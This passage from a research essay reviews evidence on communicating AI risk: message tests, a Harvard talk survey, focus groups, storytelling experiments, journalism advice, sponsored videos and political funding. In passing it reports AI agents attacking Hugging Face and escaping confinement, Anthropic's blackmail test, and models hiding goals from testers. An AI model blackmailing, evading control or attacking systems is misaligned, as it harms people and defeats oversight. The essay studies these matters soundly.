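The reach of the September warnings is compatible with Seismic's ranking. Views on X measure attention, whereas the forced-choice test measured which message people said would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues expected blunt warnings to get attention, but predicted that most people would then dismiss them and do nothing.

Evidence on how people responded is mixed. Protests stayed small, as predicted, although PauseAI's November rally was more than three times as large as its record march in February. Worry about AI also rose in YouGov's polls, and several Republican senators contradicted their president on AI.

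In a footnote to the paper, the authors suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk. That claim now looks much too strong, because a great many people engaged with the message in September, though few of them marched.

The warnings also differed from the survey messages because they came from insiders soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Survey participants in October 2025 read short lines of text and knew about none of this. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether extinction still ranks last. If it ranked higher, researchers would need another experiment to find out whether the warnings, the attack or something else caused the change.

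### An hour on extinction at Harvard

People who hear the whole argument may react differently from people who see one line of it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report on an evening event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models trained on human writing may better understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

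About 180 people attended, and 89 completed an anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one.

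| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before. The pattern among the rest fits the idea that the event gave newcomers arguments that the others already knew. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have gained more from the counterarguments. That is possible, but the 20% of experts who moved down were two people, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

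People who spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be worried already, and this audience's average estimate of the risk beforehand was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so the Harvard audience's 57% figure is an estimate of the risk under that condition.

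Social pressure may account for some of the rise, because people who have just listened politely to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Forty people who took the first survey didn't complete the second, and unimpressed people may have been quicker to leave. The two authors were also the speaker and the moderator, so both had a stake in the evening going well. They report these weaknesses in the audience and the method, but the study had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic for an hour.

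Even so, the result is a useful check on Seismic's. An hour of argument seems to have made some interested newcomers more worried about extinction, which suggests that people don't simply shut out the subject. But the result is weak evidence about people who would never have come.

### From predictions to an incident

Engagious, whose focus groups in July and August 2026 found that warnings from AI executives persuaded liberals more than conservatives, wanted a case for safety rules that would work with both. It ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, and recommends raising subjects in this order:

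1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The attack on Hugging Face, as a sign of what is starting to happen.
3. Future dangers, from people misusing AI to AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Specific rules, such as government testing, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

The researchers had planned from the start to begin with present problems, then use the audience's trust to introduce catastrophic risks. This didn't work well in the first round because they supported those risks only with the executives' warnings. In the second round, they replaced the warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering.

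The difference between the rounds is weaker evidence than a randomised test would give, because the script also changed in other ways. The later version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, who paid for the research or how large the effect was, and it doesn't report trying the topics in a different order. The evidence for including a real incident is stronger than the evidence for putting jobs and data centres before it, though that order may still be a good one.

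Participants also rejected many of the optimistic claims they heard. Engagious tested a script promising huge gains in health, food production and the economy, and few people believed it. The company doesn't say who wrote the script, and advocates of faster development might have written a more convincing one. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that governments would enforce rules properly.

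### Scientists, journalists and executives

Many campaigners assume that a warning works better when it comes from a scientist. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a similar idea with 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read that AI helps the environment or that it harms it, and attributed the message to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read neither message.

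Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to +100. The table shows how far each message moved the ratings, compared with the control group's average of 8.5:

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The messenger had almost no effect, although the content of the message had a large one. Among the many other outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger clearly mattered for only one, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. But the contrast between the messengers was mild, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Comparing a scientist with a chief executive or a local doctor might give a different result.

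Engagious's first round suggests that the messenger can affect how people respond. The executives' warnings failed with conservatives, though without a comparison group it is hard to know whether conservatives distrusted the speakers or the prediction. The best evidence that messengers matter comes from the vaccine experiment, in which Republicans responded better to an endorsement from their own party. *messages frames and messengers*, by a communications specialist, argues that AI campaigners have neglected doctors, clergy and other trusted people who aren't AI experts. None of the tests described here used such messengers.

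Another approach is to tell people what scientists as a group think. Under the gateway belief model, which comes from research on climate change, people who learn that nearly all experts agree on something become more likely to believe it themselves, and then more likely to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied this model to AI in two preregistered experiments. The consensus messages increased support for AI that serves the public good. Because they promoted a kind of AI, the result doesn't show that a consensus message would make people more worried about catastrophe.

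Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, but AI researchers have no such agreement about the risk of extinction from AI. A message that claimed a consensus among them might persuade people, but it would mislead them.

### Stories about the reader's own life

If messages about extinction fail because people can't connect it with themselves, a more personal story should help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write about an imagined event as if it had happened to them. Each person first answers questions about their life. The system then writes an opening based on the answers and offers a few words whenever the person pauses. In the first experiment, people spent about six minutes writing.

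The researchers tested the system on two subjects other than AI risk. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, some participants used the system to imagine a 14-month wait for a specialist caused by cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, some used it to imagine a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Other participants read a ready-made story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

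Writing a personal story made people feel closer to both subjects than reading the ready-made story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. An increase of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to science funding than roughly 64% of those who read the ready-made one.

Opinions about policy changed less evenly. Compared with the ready-made story, support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the change for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They had also changed the opinion questions between the experiments, which may account for part of the difference. For science funding, the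 effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject, much as newcomers' opinions changed most at Harvard.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a preregistered experiment on climate change, tested a similar idea, with less success. AI-written letters from an imagined future stirred people's emotions but didn't make them do more. A letter from a person's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger. Like the stories about science funding, the letters made a distant risk more emotional but had little effect on what people did or supported.

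It is hard to guess how well personal stories would work in messages about AI risk. Someone could easily write about losing their job to AI, or about a week in which AI agents shut down the banks. Because everyone dies in a story about extinction, readers can relate less of it to their own lives.

### More worried or better informed?

Ng objects to surveying the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he disagrees with them. He criticises campaigners who switch to data centres or jobs because those subjects test better. He thinks the public already believes data centres are much worse for the environment than the facts justify. If he is right, the message that Social Change Lab found most effective is also one of the more misleading.

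Campaigners could reply that people can sincerely worry about both jobs and extinction, and that the other side tests its messages too. *Persuasion with Precision Winning the AI Argument in the UK* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo, draws on research with the British public and members of parliament. But Ng's objection reflects a real limit of message tests. They measure whether a message persuades people, not whether it is true, so a false message can win.

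The tests also reveal little about whether people understood AI risk any better afterwards:

| Test | Which frame | Which messenger | Measure closest to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Jobs did best, existential risk worst | No comparison | None |
| Kestin and Soares | Extinction only | No comparison | Confidence in one's own estimate rose |
| Engagious | A real incident helped | Executives persuaded liberals more than conservatives | None |
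| 2025 news-article experiment | Dangers had more effect than benefits | No comparison | None |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental harm had more effect than benefit | Scientist and journalist about equal | Self-rated knowledge fell |

How confident or informed people feel is a poor guide to how much they understand. At Harvard, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among newcomers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but someone can leave a persuasive talk feeling surer and still misunderstand the argument. In the environmental experiment, people rated themselves about four or five points less informed on a 100-point scale after reading any of the messages, perhaps because a few facts made them realise how little they knew. They may have learned more than those at Harvard who grew more confident.

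A message can also raise concern about subjects it doesn't cover. In the news-article experiment, people who read about AI's dangers became more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones. People who read that AI harms the environment expected AI to be worse for humanity in general, although the message gave no information about that.

Researchers could easily add a direct test of understanding. They could show people Hubinger's September post and then ask what he gave a 10% chance, over what period, and whether he was describing today's models. They could also ask for the best argument against him. If a message raised concern, improvement in these answers would show that it had also informed people, rather than alarming them without teaching them much.

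## Proposals for better communication, and the evidence for them

Most advice on helping the public understand AI risk comes from research on other dangers, such as disease and climate change, and few people have tested it on AI.

### Advice for speakers

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a forum guide for groups working on existential risk, advises speakers to decide on their purpose first. "Inform people about AI risk" is too broad because it doesn't identify an audience or give that audience anything to do. The guide instead suggests informing people so that some choose careers in reducing the risk. A speaker with that aim would talk to students rather than pensioners, and would know what to ask of them.

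The guide also rejects the deficit model. It uses the sociologist Ortwin Renn's distinction between disputes over technical facts, over trust and over values. More information helps mainly with the first kind. A new safety test might persuade someone who thinks AI is too weak to be dangerous, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks the company would hide a bad result.

The misreadings of AI 2027 and the September warnings suggest some simple habits for making individual claims. Speakers can give the outcome, date, conditions and source for any probability, and distinguish extinction from lesser disasters. They can also explain what would change their minds and what listeners can do. Critics and sympathisers have both asked for parts of this. Ball wanted to know where Hubinger's 10% came from, and Christiano's readers had wanted a number of any kind.

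Good evidence supports adding numbers to verbal probabilities. The United Nations' climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but when David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's phrases in 24 countries, readers typically took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the phrase. Readers have even less information for interpreting Christiano's "meaningful risk", since nobody has published a scale for it.

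A numerical estimate can look more exact than it is, but admitting the uncertainty around it seems to reduce trust only slightly. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found this when they added numerical ranges to statistics such as unemployment figures. Those figures come from data, though, and a range around a personal guess about extinction may not reassure anyone.

Less research supports the proposal that speakers say publicly what would change their minds. Doing so mostly helps later, when other people can check whether the speaker kept to it. It also guards against audience capture, because a speaker who has named a test in public finds it harder to ignore the result. However, someone may meet the test only on a technicality.

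In *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, O'Connell (2026) complains that the people giving warnings fail to tell others what can be done, and never seem able to name "specific projects or companies that could be shut down". That criticism is fair to Coxon's thread but not to Sanders and Casar, who wrote a bill. The technology companies behind one recent alarm that O'Connell mocks also offered a remedy, which was for everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers).

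Research on frightening messages supports the advice. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 articles, many of them about health, and found that such messages work better when they also assure people that they can do something about the danger. Messages without this assurance still had some effect. The action also has to be possible. The forum guide points out that a perfect vaccination campaign will fail among people who can't afford the vaccine. But proposing a specific remedy drives away allies, which is why the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement left remedies out.

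### One claim, rewritten

UW News' *Q&A* (2026) introduced a discussion of AI risk by quoting Coxon's statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The statement includes an outcome and a date, but no probability, conditions or number of people who hold the belief. A researcher in a similar position could have written the following, in which all the figures are invented.

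> I have discussed this with about thirty colleagues at two companies. Most of them think AI could kill nearly everyone by the end of 2030, though few would put the chance above 10%. I put it at 5%, plus another 10% for the chance that people survive but permanently lose control. These estimates assume that companies keep racing and governments don't intervene. I reached them by judgement rather than calculation, and many researchers think they are far too high. I would worry much less if outside testers could reliably catch a model hiding its goals. You can ask your representatives to make such testing compulsory.

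The new version separates the colleagues' beliefs from the speaker's. It also rules out readings that the original allowed, for example that most people in the industry expect to be dead by 2030. But it is about six times as long, and far fewer people would have shared it.

Someone with room for only one sentence could write, "I think there's about a 5% chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2030 if companies keep racing." This is hardly longer than Coxon's sentence, but it gives the outcome, the date, the probability and the main condition, and makes clear whose estimate it is.

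Stating a probability and its date together makes them harder to separate. Thirteen days after Coxon's posts, The Irish Times published an opinion column headlined *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), and its summary put the odds of humans still existing by then at almost 90%. The headline seems to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, as paddo's blog did, though it may have had another source.

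### Advice for journalists

Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that September's coverage left the public "uncomfortably short on answers". Reporters already had guidance. In 2022, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read more than 50 news articles about AI and listed 18 common pitfalls, including repeating company statements uncritically and describing software as if it acted alone. In 2023, the Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its stylebook, with a warning against attributing human characteristics to AI systems.

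The advice about human characteristics bears on whom readers blame when something goes wrong. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's October 2025 survey at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Some respondents may have meant the companies, but a reader who takes the idea literally needs to know who built the system, who was running it and which safeguards, if any, they had switched off.

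Journalists are also told to avoid false balance, which means presenting two views as equally well supported when they aren't. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about half of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were warming the climate and that the warming was natural. The advice is harder to apply to AI, because researchers have no comparable consensus about extinction. A televised debate between LeCun and Yampolskiy would still mislead viewers, because it would present one estimate near zero and one near 99% and leave out the many researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely but possible.

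When two guests with opposing views on AI risk make experts seem more divided than they are, quoting a survey of experts might not be enough to correct the impression. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side of a question. People who also read a comment from each side thought the experts were more divided than people who saw only the numbers did. An editor who wants to show the range of opinion on AI may therefore do better to add a third guest whose views fall in the middle.

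Disclosing interests is easy, and journalists should do it for everyone they quote. Readers should know that Amodei's company could gain from rules on AI, and that a sceptic works for a competitor. News organisations should disclose their own interests too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), an article about groups that pay for videos on AI risk, discloses that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI. However, some readers will treat a disclosed interest as a refutation of the person's argument.

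Reading the original paper would have prevented several of the errors in reports on METR's graph, but it doesn't prevent sensationalism. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told an audience of video makers that his film on Anthropic's blackmail test flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the paper. Spartz had read the source more closely than most reporters, and he used what he found to make a staged test sound more frightening.

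### Joint reports and panels

A single expert's warning doesn't show the public how many other experts agree. Joint assessments are meant to show this. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts help to write. It describes the evidence without recommending policies, and it reports disagreement openly. The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Quoting that passage would have given readers a fairer picture of expert opinion than quoting any one p(doom).

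Such reports are slow to cover new events. The 2026 edition appeared months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The team has, however, begun to publish short updates between editions. Bengio is also one of the most prominent people warning of catastrophe, so sceptics may distrust a report he leads, however carefully it presents their views.

Universities can respond faster. Eight days after Coxon's posts, the University of Washington published five of its researchers' differing answers to questions about AI risk. The security researcher Franziska Roesner was somewhat alarmed by the recent hacks, mainly because companies were running complex systems without standard safeguards. Noah Smith, who works on language models, said people had heard that "the beast got out of the cage" but knew too little about how the agents had been confined. He wanted to know which tools and permissions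 they had been given. Chirag Shah partly agreed with Gebru that the companies were distracting the public, and agreed with Hinton that the security threats were real.

This format shows a range of opinion without setting two people against each other. But all five academics work at one university, and the introduction called claims like Coxon's "Terminator-esque" before any of them had spoken. Readers who already distrust academics also have no particular reason to trust these five.

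### Room for sceptics

Policy meetings about AGI can leave out people who doubt that it is coming. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending such a conference to attending a service for somebody else's faith. Salvaggio thinks the people there are sincere and well-meaning, but noticed that anyone who raised a doubt first apologised for sounding like a sceptic. The apology gave them credibility but made plain criticism harder.

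The argument is partly about safety. If experts keep telling officials that today's systems are a few years from superhuman intelligence, officials may trust those systems with work they can't do reliably. Talk of scheming machines can also hide the people responsible, as Ball complained. Salvaggio would like people at these meetings to discuss cases such as the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and changed how companies built cars.

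Salvaggio also called AI "hopelessly stupid" in that essay, which is hard to defend after the mathematics results of 2026. But a sceptic who is wrong about AI's capabilities can still be right to ask what evidence supports a claim. Organisers are unlikely to get agreement, since months of debate barely changed either group's views in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A more modest benefit is that a speaker who expects a hard question about the experimental set-up will probably describe it properly.

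### Asking the public

The forum guide cites the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of risk communication as an exchange in which the public also speaks. One way to arrange this is a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered abortion, and 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing it for any reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban, so the assembly was a good guide to what the country would accept. Belgium convened a smaller panel of 60 people on AI in 2024.

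The question put to the Irish assembly was largely about values, while a question about AI extinction also depends on forecasts that experts dispute. Whoever picks the experts could therefore decide much of the outcome. An assembly also informs its members far better than it informs everyone else, and a government can ignore its conclusions.

Americans seem to want the debate about AI policy to cover both science and the public's values. When Eom and colleagues asked how much of the future debate should focus on each, the average answer was 57% on science and 42% on values. That is a large share for values in a subject that experts tend to present as technical. The survey described AI with everyday examples such as self-driving cars and face recognition, so people might answer differently about a debate over extinction.

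### Paying for videos

Reports and assemblies reach few people, so safety groups have begun to pay for videos. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. When the Inquirer article appeared in April, everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

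The most detailed accounts come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* describes its first two long films, one about the AI 2027 scenario and one about MechaHitler, the name that Musk's chatbot Grok gave itself in 2025. Including staff time, the AI 2027 film cost about $160,000, or just under two cents for each of its 8.9 million views. The MechaHitler film cost about $174,000, or about six cents for each of its 2.7 million views.

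Videos can be compared with advertising by how long people watch them. Abramovitch and Chen collected figures for many channels in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, whose title refers to an organisation that ranks charities by what they achieve per dollar. Mox, which was recruiting for a paid fellowship for video makers, gave its own estimate.

| Way of getting people to watch | Minutes watched per dollar |
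|---|---|
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | About 8 |
| Super Bowl advert | About 8 |
| Paying people the average global wage to watch | About 10 |
| AI safety videos, according to Mox | About 120 |
| 80,000 Hours' MechaHitler film | About 145 |
| 80,000 Hours' AI 2027 film | About 525 |

The first two rows leave out the cost of making the video, so good films have a larger advantage than the table shows. But both films were successes. 80,000 Hours had expected only 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first, and at 50,000 views it would have cost over $3 a view.

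Abramovitch and Chen's figure of 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar for good channels is harder to interpret. They multiplied the minutes watched by three scores, for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message and how much they agree with that message. The scores are personal judgements, and Abramovitch invited readers to substitute their own. They compared the result with about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar for adverts, so the scores account for part of the gap. One creator objected that errors in his viewing figures and costs had given his short videos a result of 18 instead of 389. Abramovitch defended the cost figure but accepted that the data probably contained mistakes.

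A bigger problem is that viewing minutes don't measure what anyone learned or did. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the estimates, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is action. The 80,000 Hours team admits that it has no good data on who watches or whether the films change behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. On that guess, the AI 2027 film cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading.

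A large audience also doesn't guarantee a clear message. One commenter complained that the AI 2027 film didn't make clear how much the scenario depends on its authors' guesses. The average viewer watched 29% of the film, so most people would have missed a caveat near the end.

### Who pays, and who admits it

The AI industry spends far more than this on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which don't reveal their donors. It wasn't all on one side, as the total includes donations from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain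 ground* (2026) reported that by October safety groups had become a major funding force, while the best-known group opposing regulation had received no new donations in the latest quarter.

Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political group that technology investors support, was reportedly paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* recounts the *WIRED* investigation of the campaign. The story came out after a marketing agency offered a *WIRED* reporter a place in the campaign, according to Rafael (2026), in *Multimillion-dollar campaign pays influencers to portray Chinese AI as a threat*.

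Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry, and only three urged caution. The evidence is indirect, mainly tracking links that Model Republic traced to a marketing firm, which declined to comment. Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. Plunkett's sarcastic *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (2026) notes that AI companies also pay influencers for ordinary product promotion, in deals worth up to $600,000.

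Safety groups have copied many of these methods:

| Group | What it paid for or announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | An $8 million advertising campaign, and a plan to spend $100,000 a month on creators |
| Public First Action | A $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards |
| Frame Fellowship | Eight weeks of support for creators, who had to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society |
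| Center for AI Safety | Three projects to mobilise creators and the music industry |

The figures for the advertising campaign come from *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026), and those for Public First Action come from *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The Inquirer article covers the creators' fund and the fellowship, and the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced its own projects in October.

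Viewers need to know about such payments to judge what they are watching. American rules on endorsements require a clear disclosure if a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect the connection, as Terms.Law's *Sponsorships, Affiliates & AI* (2025) explains. But regulators wrote those rules with products in mind, and how they apply to an opinion about AI policy is less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) found that campaigns' payments are often hidden from viewers.

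Sponsors have a reason not to disclose that they paid for content. In 2020, Martin Eisend and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that disclosures help people recognise sponsored content but make them somewhat less favourable to the brand behind it. But a safety group that wants the public to trust its warnings probably has more to lose from being caught hiding its sponsorship than from disclosing it.

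Viewers also can't tell from a label what the presenter thinks. Hank Green, whose company makes SciShow, said he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views on AI, and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. When a presenter who doubts the danger runs a sponsored video about it, the video may be honest, but viewers could easily take it for his own warning. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, objects to the spending on both sides. She thinks it has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

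### Whether to lead with jobs or children

Some campaigners fear extinction most but talk first about jobs or children because those subjects persuade more people. The best argument for this approach is that the harms are real and many of the remedies are the same. A law requiring companies to report accidents would cover both a chatbot that harms a teenager and an agent that escapes a test. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about everyday harms can create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce catastrophic risks. Similarly, a doctor who is worried about cancer can honestly begin by telling a smoker how much money he would save by quitting.

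Coalitions often include groups that support the same proposal for different reasons. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of trade unions and religious groups as well as ControlAI and Pause AI. A teachers' union can want humans kept in charge without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The Future of Life Institute has also agreed to help the state of Florida protect families from dangerous AI companions, which would be worth doing even if superintelligence never arrived.

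The best argument against using concerns such as automation to win support for action on AGI risk is that the remedies sometimes differ, and the audience can't tell when they do unless it knows what the campaigner wants. A warehouse worker who signs a petition about automation may want retraining and a say in how his employer uses robots. If the organisers count his signature as support for a ban on superintelligence, they have used his name for something he never considered. Opponents can then truthfully accuse them of manipulation, and the organisers lose the chance to find out whether he would have listened to their real concern.

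Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now studies how AI can evade human control, thinks people would listen to warnings about AI. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and finds that they usually want to hear more. Strangers may listen out of politeness, so this is weaker evidence than Seismic's message test. Unlike survey respondents, though, the people he talks to can ask questions.

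The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed judging deception by whether it could be defended in public, to the people it affects. A campaign about jobs passes that test if its proposals would help workers and its organisers say openly that they also fear something worse, but fails if it depends on supporters not finding out about that fear. The same test applies to campaigns funded by people with a stake in AI. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) and a team at the investigative outlet Bellingcat analysed more than 300 video campaigns funded by AI super PACs. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Few voters would have guessed from either message who had paid for it.

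Researchers could test how much a campaign relies on concealment. They could show all participants the same message about jobs, tell a random half that its authors worry mainly about extinction, and compare how many in each half sign the campaign's petition.
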